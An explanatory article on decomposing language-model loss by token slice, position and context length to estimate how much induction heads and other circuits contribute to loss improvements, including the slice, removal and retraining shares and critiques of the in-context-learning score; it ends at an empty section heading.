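# Splitting language model loss by token and context to measure what a circuit contributes

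## Per-token loss, average loss and induction heads

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Researchers track progress with the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. The loss is an average over a very large number of predictions, so researchers who keep the individual values can also average them separately for different groups, such as early and late tokens, or repeated and new text. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute internally, use these splits to estimate how much of an improvement comes from one circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

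The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model reads "She poured the tea into the" and gives the next word, "cup", a probability of 0.25. The loss on "cup" is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. A nat is like a bit, but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and every halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats, whether it goes from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001. Raising the probability of a common word from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore lowers its loss by only 0.59 nats, while raising the probability of a rare surname from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers its loss by 4.61. As a result, large improvements on a small number of tokens that the model used to predict very badly can change the average loss a lot.

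The aggregate loss is the mean of these per-token losses over a fixed set of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averages over contexts of 1,024 tokens and in some cases reports the loss for particular tokens within the context. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same average as a sum over contextualized tokens. A contextualized token is one occurrence of a token together with the text before it, so "cup" on page 3 and "cup" on page 90 are different contextualized tokens, each with its own loss.

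Improvements in average loss are usually small. In the trend that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, doubling a model's parameter count multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so a model at 3.00 nats would drop to 2.85. That average improvement of 0.15 nats could come from a slight gain on every token, or from a gain of 1.5 nats on a tenth of the tokens and none on the rest.

### Splitting a change in the average

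Take a text of N tokens and a rule that puts each contextualized token into exactly one of K groups, or slices. If slice k holds n_k tokens and their mean loss is L_k, the losses inside it add up to n_k × L_k. Summing over the slices gives the total loss on the text, and dividing by N gives the average:

L = w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2 + … + w_K L_K, where w_k = n_k / N

Each weight w_k is just the slice's fraction of the tokens. Now measure the loss on the same text under a second condition, for instance after more training. The slices have the same members as before, so the weights are the same, and subtracting one line from the other leaves

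ΔL = w_1 ΔL_1 + w_2 ΔL_2 + … + w_K ΔL_K

The change in the aggregate loss equals the sum, over slices, of each slice's fraction of the tokens times the change in its mean loss.

Suppose 100 tokens out of 1,000 repeat something from earlier in the text. More training lowers the mean loss on those 100 from 3.0 to 1.5 nats, and on the other 900 from 3.0 to 2.9. The mean loss over all 1,000 tokens then falls by 0.24 nats. The repeated tokens contribute 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 nats of that improvement, or 62.5%, and the others contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

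The contributions add up to the total improvement however the tokens are divided, not only when they are split by repetition. If we split the same tokens by odd and even position, the two contributions again sum to exactly 0.24, probably with about 0.12 from each. A split by first letter also gives the right sum, with one letter contributing the most. The arithmetic alone therefore shows where the loss improved, but not why. The result may still be a finding about repetition, but between two points in training a model also learns grammar and facts about the world, which can lower the loss on repeated tokens without any copying mechanism.

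The identity requires slices that don't overlap, cover the whole text, and contain the same tokens in both conditions. A slice such as "tokens the model predicts well" breaks the last requirement if it is judged separately in each condition, because the slice weights shift and the subtraction leaves extra terms.

There is also a reason not to picture the contributions as slices of a pie. Some tokens get worse while the average gets better. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how far the two cancel. They divided the size of the net change by the sum of all the individual changes with their signs dropped, and subtracted the result from one:

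D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

Here Δℓ_i is the change in loss on token i. D is 0 when every token's loss moves in the same direction, and it approaches 1 as improvements on some tokens cancel increases in loss on others. During an abrupt slowdown early in the training of their models, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, each nat of net improvement is the difference between 10.5 nats of improvement and 9.5 nats of increased loss. The tokens that improved then account for 1,050% of the net improvement, and the tokens that got worse account for minus 950%. These percentages are correct, but calling them "shares" becomes misleading when D is this high.

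### What to compare with what

A change in loss needs two conditions, and researchers work with four pairs of them.

Researchers can compare per-token losses between two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments of one training run. For the Anthropic study *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saved 200 checkpoints of each of their small models and ran every one over the same 10,000 excerpts of 512 tokens, which gave over five million per-token losses for each checkpoint. The weakness of the comparison is that every weight may have changed between the two checkpoints.

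Researchers can also use per-token loss to compare two architectures trained on the same data, such as a one-layer and a two-layer network. If only the two-layer network can form a certain circuit, that circuit may explain why it predicts some tokens better, though the second layer could also help in other ways.

A narrower comparison is between a trained model and the same model with a component ablated. Ablation means disabling the component while the model runs, for example by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output, and leaving the rest of the weights unchanged. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), ablating induction heads increased the loss more for tokens later in the text.

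Finally, researchers can leave the network unchanged and vary the input, by having the model predict the same token with more and with less of the preceding text. These are two contextualized tokens with the same target. The difference between their losses measures how much the additional text improved the prediction, whichever internal mechanisms the model used.

### How an induction head works

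Induction heads are the circuit that researchers have studied most closely in this way. They rely on the fact that what followed a word once in a text is likely to follow it again. If a page mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, the next word is probably "Lovelace". The usual notation for this rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B].

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position gets. The head then collects information from all those positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the vector at the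 current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head attends is separable from what it copies, because the two depend on different weight matrices.

Suppose token A is at position 40, B is at position 41, and A appears again at position 90. The model has to predict the token at position 91. The small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed make this prediction in three steps.

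1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it. At position 41 it therefore adds a record of A to the vector that already represents B.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head proper, forms a query from the A at position 90. Its keys draw on the records that the previous-token head left behind, so the key that matches is the one at position 41, where the record reads A. The attention lands on B, one place after the earlier A.
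3. The induction head copies the identity of B from position 41 to position 90, and this raises the model's score for B as the next token.

When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the very first token of the text and contributes next to nothing.

One layer isn't enough for this, because a head computes its attention weight from the vectors at two positions, and the vector for B initially contains no information about the token before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the problem as B and the second A sharing no information until an earlier layer supplies some. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which used a synthetic copying task, the heads for both halves of the circuit appeared at the same time, in consecutive layers, as the loss dropped.

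In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of how complete the three-step story is. His group replaced the attention weights of a head in two-layer models with an idealised version, and measured how much of the loss increase from ablating the head this substitute recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. Even in a very small model, roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution came from something outside these simple rules.

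In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second way to build the circuit, in which the first head finds the earlier A and passes on its position, and the second head moves that position forward by one.

### Recognising an induction head

Working out a mechanism from the weights is hard in large networks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must do both prefix matching and copying. In prefix matching, the head attends from a token that has occurred before to the token that immediately followed the earlier occurrence. In copying, the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to.

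In ordinary prose, a head might score well on this test without matching anything, just by attending to a word that would fit well next. Random tokens make the test more demanding because no token fits better than another, so the head has to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it.

Olsson and colleagues computed the prefix-matching score by drawing 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeating the sequence four times and averaging the relevant attention weights. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens that appears twice. A token at position i in the second copy also appears at position i − N, so the token to copy is at i − N + 1. The score is the average attention weight from i to i − N + 1, and it ranges from 0 to 1. To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues computed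 how much a head's output raises the score of the attended token compared with all the other tokens in the sample.

In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best heads across eight small open models had prefix-matching scores from 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Below the top, the scores form a continuum, so any list of "the induction heads" in a model depends on a cutoff. Heads that score high on prefix matching also don't always score high on copying. One head that Olsson and colleagues found to be involved in translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. A list of top-scoring heads can also leave out much of what produces a model's gain on repeated text. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five top-scoring heads of each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain on repeated random text.

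### Why induction heads became the test case

Scaling laws are smooth curves that relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the compute used to train it. Olsson and colleagues compared them to thermodynamics, which relates a few bulk quantities such as temperature and pressure, and compared interpretability to the study of single particles. Machine learning lacked a theory like the one that connects these two levels in physics, and they proposed the appearance of induction heads as the first link they knew of between scaling laws and interpretability.

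Induction heads formed in a short window early in training. In the same window, tokens late in the text became much easier to predict, and the average loss curve had a visible bump. Such a bump is unusual because most new abilities, including arithmetic, would have far too small an effect to see on a curve that averages over so many tokens.

Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might explain why models with fewer than two layers depart from the scaling laws that deeper models follow, an exception Kaplan and colleagues had found earlier. A one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, so the explanation is plausible. But a one-layer transformer also can't perform any other computation that needs two heads in sequence, and Olsson and colleagues considered the contrast between one-layer and deeper models weak evidence on its own.

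"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that induction heads might be the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning in large models, where "in-context learning" means the fall in loss from early to late tokens in a text. The paper rates its evidence for "majority" as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

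## What it means for a circuit to account for a share of a loss improvement

The claim that induction heads account for the "majority" of in-context learning is a claim about a fraction. The numerator is the number of nats that induction heads are responsible for, and the denominator is the loss improvement to be explained. Researchers can define the numerator in three ways and the denominator in at least four. Depending on the choice, the same circuit in the same model can account for around 90% of the improvement or for 1%.

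### Three shares

Suppose a circuit forms between two checkpoints of a training run, while the aggregate loss falls from L_before to L_after.

The slice share is the part of that fall in loss that occurs on a chosen slice S. If the circuit copies text, S might be the repeated text.

slice share = w_S × (L_S,before − L_S,after) / (L_before − L_after)

As before, w_S is the slice's fraction of the tokens. The slice share answers the question of where in the text the model improved.

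For the removal share, researchers ablate the circuit in the later checkpoint and measure the new aggregate loss, L_ablated.

removal share = (L_ablated − L_after) / (L_before − L_after)

This answers how much the trained model depends on the circuit, given that all its other weights developed alongside it.

For the retraining share, researchers train another model on the same data while preventing the circuit from forming, and measure the loss the model reaches, L_without.

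retraining share = (L_without − L_after) / (L_before − L_after)

This answers how much worse training would have gone without the circuit, when the other weights are free to make up for it.

The names aren't standard, but researchers use these quantities. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) published a slice-share formula for the gap between two architectures in *Zoology*. They wanted to know why models built on gated convolutions, which mix information between positions through learned filters, predict text slightly worse than models with attention. Their slice was the tokens that complete a word pair that has already appeared in the context and is rare in training. They read the result as the part of the gap that would close if the weaker model matched the attention model on that slice, by whatever mechanism.

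### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Repeated tokens are 10% of the text, and a copying circuit forms between the two checkpoints.

| Mean loss in nats | Repeats (10%) | Other tokens (90%) | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.55 |
| Later checkpoint | 1.50 | 3.30 | 3.12 |
| Later checkpoint, circuit ablated | 3.00 | 3.28 | 3.252 |
| Separate model trained without the circuit | 2.30 | 3.30 | 3.20 |

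The aggregate loss falls by 0.43 nats. Repeats contribute 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 nats of this, a slice share of 58%. Ablating the circuit adds 0.132 nats to the loss, a removal share of 31%. The model trained without the circuit has a final loss 0.08 nats higher, a retraining share of 19%.

All three are correct, and the table shows why they differ. Ablating the circuit removes only 0.15 of the 0.25 nats gained on repeats. The other 0.10 came from something that still works without the circuit, such as better grammar, or from redundant heads that take over when the circuit is gone, a complication with any ablation. Ablation also lowers the loss on the other tokens slightly, from 3.30 to 3.28, so the circuit was adding 0.018 nats to the average loss there. Removing it therefore raises the average loss by 0.15 − 0.018 = 0.132 nats. The separate model developed without the circuit throughout training,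 and other mechanisms made up 0.052 of those 0.132 nats.

A circuit's share of a loss improvement is very similar to the attributable fraction, a number epidemiologists have argued about for decades. The attributable fraction is the proportion of a disease that would disappear if some exposure did. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that this interpretation makes sense only when the intervention that removes the exposure is specified. For example, if a country greatly reduced obesity, the effect on mortality would depend on whether people had changed how they eat and exercise or had liposuction. Ablation and retraining are likewise different interventions with different effects, so a circuit's contribution has no single value until someone specifies how the circuit is removed.

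### From the slice to the circuit

The slice share is the easiest of these numbers to compute because it needs only per-token losses, which researchers may already have saved. If 58% of the improvement fell on repeats, we can conclude that the copying circuit produced 58% of the improvement only if four conditions hold.

The slice has to include every token that the circuit helps predict. Arora and colleagues count only exact repeats of a word pair, but they note that models may also recall more loosely. For example, if a text says that an iPhone was outside the writer's budget and that the writer bought an Android phone instead, a model can use the earlier mention of cost to predict "cheaper" after "It was much". The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found shows a circuit itself doing something like this. As the model reads the German version of a sentence, the head attends to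 the English word whose translation comes next, which helps the model predict German words that haven't yet appeared in the text. A slice of exact repeats leaves out such tokens, which makes the slice share too low.

Widening the slice would include them, but it would also include more tokens that improved for other reasons, and a slice containing all tokens has a share of 100%. Levine describes the same problem in epidemiology. An attributable fraction grows whenever the exposure is defined more broadly to include people whose risk is higher than that of the people still outside it. A researcher could treat being older than 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer and report a fraction of 100% without learning anything about what causes the disease.

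The inference also requires that nothing else improved the slice. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, over 75% of the final in-context learning appears in the window in which induction heads form, but they caution against crediting all of it to induction heads. They suggest that the model may be learning a general trick in that window, which is to have a head in one layer use the output of a head in an earlier one. Other mechanisms that need this trick could then form at the same time as induction heads and improve predictions of the same tokens. Large models have more heads available for such mechanisms, so above some size these mechanisms might even contribute more than induction heads do.

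The circuit must also neither help nor harm predictions in the rest of the text. Induction heads raise the loss on some tokens. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, which Olsson and colleagues used as an illustration, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. A model that has just acquired induction heads predicts "Dursley" again, and its loss on "Potter" goes up. A slice of repeated pairs excludes this token because "Mrs Potter" is a new pair, so the slice's share includes the circuit's successes, such as the last piece of "Dursleys", but not its mistakes.

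Finally, the reference loss has to be the loss the model would have reached if trained without the circuit. The early checkpoint's loss is a poor substitute, because the model would have kept improving even without the circuit. In the invented example, the model trained without the circuit reaches a loss of 2.3 nats on repeated tokens. Compared with that model, the circuit lowers the loss by 0.8 nats per repeated token, whereas comparing with the early checkpoint gives 2.5 nats.

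The circuit may have sped up an improvement that would have happened anyway. *Causal models in epidemiology* discusses the medical version of this, which Greenland and Robins analysed in 1988. A workplace allergen may give asthma to someone who would have developed it later anyway. The allergen still caused the illness to occur when it did, but the usual formulas can't account for such cases and generally underestimate how much disease the exposure contributed to. Similarly, a circuit that only brings learning forward could have a large retraining share halfway through training and almost none at the end, even though the finished model still uses it all the time.

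Tokens missing from the slice make the slice share too low, while other mechanisms, harm outside the slice, and improvements that would have happened anyway make it too high. So if the slice share is 58%, the circuit's actual contribution could be higher or lower without further evidence to narrow it down.

### What to divide by

The same number of nats can be a large or small share, depending on which loss improvement is the denominator. The example so far used the drop in loss over one training window, but there are at least three other natural choices.

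One way to measure the improvement is from initialization. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, as in the models of Olsson and colleagues, its loss starts near ln 65,536 = 11.09 nats. By the later checkpoint in the example, the loss has fallen by 7.97 nats.

The share can also be measured against the loss above the text's irreducible entropy, which is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because it can't know exactly what a writer will say next. Nobody can observe this entropy directly, so any share that uses it depends on an estimate. If the entropy in the example is 1.55 nats, the model's loss at the early checkpoint can fall by at most another 2.00 nats.

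Researchers can also divide by the gap between two architectures. Suppose an architecture that can't form the circuit reaches a loss of 3.27 nats on the same text and 2.9 nats on repeats. The gap is then 0.15 nats.

| Denominator | Size (nats) | Slice share | Removal share | Retraining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training window | 0.43 | 58% | 31% | 19% |
| Loss since initialization | 7.97 | 12% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
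| Loss above the entropy floor | 2.00 | 12.5% | 6.6% | 4% |
| Gap between architectures | 0.15 | 93% | 88% | 53% |

The numerator is 0.132 nats in every row of the removal column and 0.08 nats in every row of the retraining column, but the numerator of the slice share changes with the starting point. Measured from initialization, the slice share is 12%, barely more than the slice's 10% of the tokens, because most of what a model learns first, such as which words are common, helps on nearly all tokens. The gap between architectures gives the highest shares because the two models are almost the same except for what the circuit does.

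Each of these denominators is valid, but a share is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. For example, induction heads can explain most of the improvement during a short window early in training without explaining most of the improvement over training as a whole. Olsson and colleagues similarly consider the case that induction heads drive in-context learning more solid at the moment of transition than at the end of training. By then a lot may have changed inside the model, even though the amount of in-context learning stayed constant. They also point out that the same improvement in nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. Early in training, simple statistics about which word follows which give a large improvement, whereas later gains require more sophisticated mechanisms. Two circuits with equal shares in nats may therefore differ a lot in how hard they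 were to learn.

Shares with different denominators also can't be added. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that no one has at the same time. One affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30% and triples it. Calculated separately, the attributable fractions are 0.167 and 0.375, which add up to 0.542. Calculated together, the two exposures account for only about 0.44 of the disease. The results differ even though the exposures don't interact, because each separate calculation leaves the other exposure's cases out of its total. Adding the shares of two circuits from two papers can produce the same error.

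The slice share also depends on the test text. If 20% of the tokens in the example were repeats and the losses within each slice stayed the same, the slice share would rise from 58% to 76% with no change to the model's weights. Arora and colleagues found relatively many repeated word pairs in scientific papers, computer code and posts on programming forums, so a copying circuit would probably look more important on those than on ordinary web pages. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) raised this objection to the way geneticists split variation in a trait into parts due to genes and environment. Their equation balances by definition, and its terms depend on which genes and environments are common in the population, so the result describes that population and not how genes and environment act in general.

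### Nats and perplexity

Many papers report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss in nats, so a loss of 3.12 is a perplexity of 22.6. On average, a model with that perplexity is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22.6 equally likely tokens.

Converting the example from loss to perplexity changes the shares. Perplexity falls from 34.8 to 22.6 between the checkpoints, and ablating the circuit raises it to 25.8. The removal share is then 26% instead of 31%, and the retraining share is 15.5% instead of 19%. Perplexity is exponential in loss, so a nat adds more perplexity at high loss than at low loss. Both shares are smaller because the circuit's contribution is at the low-loss end of the range.

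A bigger problem with the slice share is that the slices' perplexity improvements don't add up to the overall improvement. Repeats improve from a perplexity of 54.6 to 4.5, and the other tokens improve from 33.1 to 27.1. Weighted by the number of tokens, those changes are 5.0 and 5.4, which add up to 10.4, while the overall perplexity improves by 12.2. About 14% of the improvement belongs to neither slice, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so averaging the slices' perplexities doesn't give the overall perplexity. Arora and colleagues report perplexities in their results but use log-probabilities to calculate shares.

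### Shares above 100% and below zero

A slice's share of a loss improvement exceeds 100% whenever the loss on the rest of the text gets worse. Arora and colleagues compared attention with two gated-convolution models called Hyena and RWKV. Their formula caps the share of the gap that falls on recall tokens at 100%, so the published share is exactly 100.0% in three of the comparisons. Recalculating without the cap from their perplexities, with recall tokens at 6.4% of the text, gives roughly 103% for Hyena and 112% for RWKV at the smaller size, and 116% for RWKV at the larger. In all three cases, the convolution model predicts the other tokens slightly better than attention does, so it would have a lower overall loss if it matched attention on recall. The cap hides this and lowers any average that includes these models, such as their headline figure of 82%.

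A removal share can exceed 100% because later parts of a network adapt to the circuit during training. If ablation in the invented example had raised the loss to 3.70, higher than before the circuit existed, the removal share would be 135%. Olsson and colleagues describe one way this could happen in models with MLP layers, which process the vector at each position separately. Ablating a head may change the input to an MLP layer so much that the layer's neurons stop working properly, even if the head had no meaningful role of its own. Part of the added loss would then come from the disrupted MLP layer.

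A removal share can also be negative. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the mean loss at the 50th token minus the mean loss at the 500th. In their small attention-only models, most of the heads that aren't induction heads increased this score when ablated, so their shares of in-context learning are negative. Olsson and colleagues attribute this to tokens that are predictable both from general knowledge of the language and from the context. If ablation damages the general knowledge, context can reduce the loss by more, so the score rises even though the model hasn't improved. In one of their six-layer models, ablating one induction head also changed the score in the opposite direction from usual, which they couldn't explain.

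A retraining share is negative when the model trained without the circuit has the lower loss. The circuit may have used capacity that would have lowered the loss more elsewhere. The difference could also be chance, because two runs of the same training setup rarely end at the same loss. Researchers can therefore conclude little from a difference of 0.08 nats until they know how much the loss varies from run to run.

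### When two causes need each other

The shares of different components may not add up to the whole, even if they are all measured with the same method, denominator and text. Lewontin explained why with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But when one man only makes mortar for his partner to build with, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't tell us who contributed more, because neither man would have built any wall alone.

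In an induction circuit, the induction head can't find what to copy without the previous-token head. Suppose that in the invented example, ablating either head stops the copying completely and has no other effect. Each head then has a removal share of 31%, and the two shares add up to 61%, although ablating both heads at once removes only 31% of the improvement.

This effect can be large. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses data on lung cancer among workers. The risk was 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For workers exposed to both, removing smoking would lower the risk by 85% and removing asbestos would lower it by 79%, which adds up to 164%.

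To get shares that add up to 100%, Luo and colleagues first assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer. They then attribute a case entirely to one exposure if only that exposure was active in causing it, and half to each if both were active. This gives 51.8% to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos, and the remaining 2.7% to whatever would have caused the cancer anyway. Splitting joint cases in half is a choice that the data alone don't determine. In a 2011 case about two sources of asbestos, the UK Supreme Court put full responsibility on the workplace exposure, although it had raised the risk by only about 18%. For a circuit of two heads, it is usually most informative to report one share for the whole circuit rather than divide the credit between the heads.

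Some joint effects can be divided cleanly among their causes. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, begins by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can answer this because separate laws give the two forces, and the forces add. Olsson and colleagues note that an attention-only transformer's scores for possible next tokens are also nearly a sum, with one term per head, as long as researchers hold the attention patterns fixed while they ablate. This is largely why Olsson and colleagues trust ablation most in these models.

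With MLP layers, the separate shares no longer add up to the joint share. An MLP layer may use information from two heads and still work reasonably well with one of them. Ablating either head alone then raises the loss only a little, but ablating both raises it a lot, so the separate shares sum to less than the joint one. Shapley values, which average a component's effect over every order of removal, make the shares add up again, but using them to assign shares is also a choice.

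## Splitting loss by position and by length of context

Position is the easiest property to sort tokens by, because it requires no judgement about what a token means or whether it repeats earlier text. Later tokens also have more text before them, so a copying circuit has more to copy from. The argument that induction heads account for most in-context learning began with splitting loss by position.

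### Loss by token index

Let L(t) be the mean loss on all tokens at position t, their token index. If every text in the test set has T tokens, each index holds the same fraction of them, and the aggregate loss is the plain average of the curve:

L = (L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)) / T

Kaplan and colleagues plotted this curve for contexts of 1,024 tokens. For a model of a given size, loss falls roughly as a power law in t, quickly over the first few tokens and then more and more slowly. They suggested that correlations between words may weaken as a power law with distance, or that the shape may come from the architecture and how it learns. Larger models had lower loss at every index except the first, and their loss fell faster over the early tokens. Within a single training run, the model learned short-range information before longer-range correlations.

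Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean either falling loss at later token indices or few-shot learning, in which a model gets better at a task, such as translation, after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose falling loss because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks. They acknowledge that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour, and a change in falling loss needn't come with a change in few-shot learning, or the reverse.

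### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues tracked the curve through training with one number, the difference between the mean losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. Their paper defines this score as the 500th-token loss minus the 50th-token loss, which is negative when later tokens are easier to predict. The results section uses the opposite sign, so a higher score there means more in-context learning.

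The choice of tokens 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary. By token 50, a model usually has enough text to identify the language and type of document, and token 500 is near the end of the 512-token excerpts.

The score followed much the same course across 34 models, except that the ordinary one-layer model never developed much in-context learning. The score was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. For the small models, the paper elsewhere puts this transition at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. A scheduled change in the training settings is unlikely to have caused the transition. Weight decay changed only afterward, and the learning-rate warm-up, which covered the first 1.5 billion tokens, ended partway through the transition in the small models.

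A jump in the loss difference between two token indices could depend on which two were chosen, so Olsson and colleagues also computed the derivative of loss with respect to the logarithm of the token index. This measures how much the loss falls for a given percentage increase in context. Before the transition, the loss largely stopped improving at around token 50, but afterwards it kept improving well beyond that point, so the jump wasn't specific to token 500.

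The logarithm also makes the score easier to interpret. If loss fell linearly with ln t between tokens 50 and 500, a score of 0.4 nats would mean that loss dropped by 0.4 / ln 10 = 0.17 nats per unit of ln t, or 0.12 nats each time the context doubled.

More surprisingly, the score is about the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. When Olsson and colleagues instead compared the loss at token 8,192, the last in their longest contexts, with the loss at various earlier tokens, the differences again varied only slightly between the large models. Larger models predict better at every index, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens.

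Two invented curves show how this can happen. Suppose a smaller model's loss at index t is 4 + 3t^(−0.4) and a larger model's is 2.5 + 4.5t^(−0.55).

| Token index | Smaller model (nats) | Larger model (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.19 | 3.77 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 4.63 | 3.02 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 4.25 | 2.65 | 1.6 |

Both models have a score of about 0.4 nats, although the larger model's loss is 1.6 nats lower at token 500. Almost all of that gap opens before token 50, which the score doesn't measure. The larger model may use the first few words much better, or it may store more information about the world and depend less on those words. In either case, a claim about "the majority of in-context learning" based on this score covers only what happens between tokens 50 and 500.

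### The 75% argument

Over 75% of the final in-context learning score forms as induction heads appear. Olsson and colleagues write that one could naively conclude from this that the heads are responsible for that much of in-context learning. The two changes coincide in many models, so chance is a poor explanation, and the simplest remaining explanation is that the heads cause the improvement.

The rounded figures alone give a slightly lower percentage. A rise from just under 0.15 to 0.4 nats is about 62.5% of the final score, and the score would have to start below 0.10 for the rise to exceed 75%. The percentage is also a share of the final score, not of the aggregate loss, so even 100% wouldn't show how much of the model's overall improvement came from induction heads.

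The main objection is that there may be a shared cause. Models may be learning in this window to compose layers in general, which would let other mechanisms form alongside induction heads. Suppose 0.30 of the final 0.40 nats forms in the window, 0.18 from induction heads and 0.12 from other composed heads. The curves would look as they do now, with 75% of the final score forming as induction heads appear, but induction heads would account for only 45% of it. Saving more checkpoints wouldn't separate the two contributions, because both kinds of head would still appear together.

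The timing is less certain for the large models. The small models have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, so dozens fall inside the transition. The large models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, at intervals that double. In the large models that kept the same number of tokens per step, the checkpoints around the transition are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one of these lies between 2.5 and 5 billion, so two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous.

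The 34 models are also not 34 independent tests. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. But they saw the transition again in small models trained only on books, so it is less likely to be an accident of one dataset.

A third problem is that the loss at token 50 keeps improving after the transition. Suppose the losses at tokens 50 and 500 are 3.4 and 3.0 nats just after the transition, and 2.9 and 2.5 at the end of training. The score is 0.4 nats both times, although both losses have fallen by half a nat. The 0.4 nats just after the transition might come from copying names and phrases, while the 0.4 nats at the end of training might need subtler uses of context, because by then the model predicts many of the repeated names without help from context.

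It is also odd that the score stays so flat. If models get better at using context while the remaining improvements get harder, the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly, at every size and for most of training. Olsson and colleagues call this a mystery and suggest that what a model can learn from context may overlap little with what it can learn in other ways, in which case the improvements from context wouldn't get harder at all.

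The moving baseline can also make the score understate the effect of induction heads. A text can repeat itself within its first 49 tokens, so induction heads lower the loss at token 50 as well. If they lower it by 0.10 nats there and by 0.35 at token 500, the score rises by only 0.25.

Given these objections, the 75% figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what induction heads contribute. It would be too high if other mechanisms form in the same window, and too low if the heads also help at token 50. It's still good evidence that something important for using distant context develops in that window.

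### Different tokens at different positions

The score compares the loss on the 50th token of each text with the loss on the 500th. Because these are different tokens, part of the difference in loss may come from the kind of text that tends to appear at each position.

This is easiest to see when documents have different lengths. For example, half the documents in a test set might be news items of 300 tokens and the other half code files of 1,000 tokens. If a model's loss is 3.2 nats on news and 2.0 on code at every position, the mean loss at token 50 is 2.6. Only the code files reach token 500, so the mean there is 2.0 and the score is 0.6 nats, even though the model makes no use of distant context. If an earlier checkpoint had a loss of 4.0 on both, the score would also have risen from 0 to 0.6 during training, only because the loss fell further on code than on news.

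Olsson and colleagues avoid this version of the problem because all their excerpts have 512 tokens, so every excerpt contributes one token to each average. But the kind of text can still differ by position. If excerpts begin where documents begin, early positions contain more titles, bylines and opening sentences, which may be harder or easier to predict than the body.

Researchers can remove this difference by joining all documents into one stream and cutting it at random points, so that any word is equally likely to appear at any index. However, an excerpt may then contain the end of one document and the start of another, so the token at index 500 may have far fewer than 499 tokens of relevant context. In TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by language models, most stories end within 200 tokens, so a 500-token excerpt usually spans several unrelated stories.

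The one-layer model was tested on the same text, so any difference in difficulty between the 50th and 500th tokens applied to it too, yet it never developed much of a score. Easier text at token 500 therefore can't be the main reason the deeper models reach 0.4 nats, unless only deeper models can exploit what makes it easier. The mix of text also doesn't easily explain why the score rises so abruptly, because the mix is the same at every checkpoint.

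### Scoring the same token with less context

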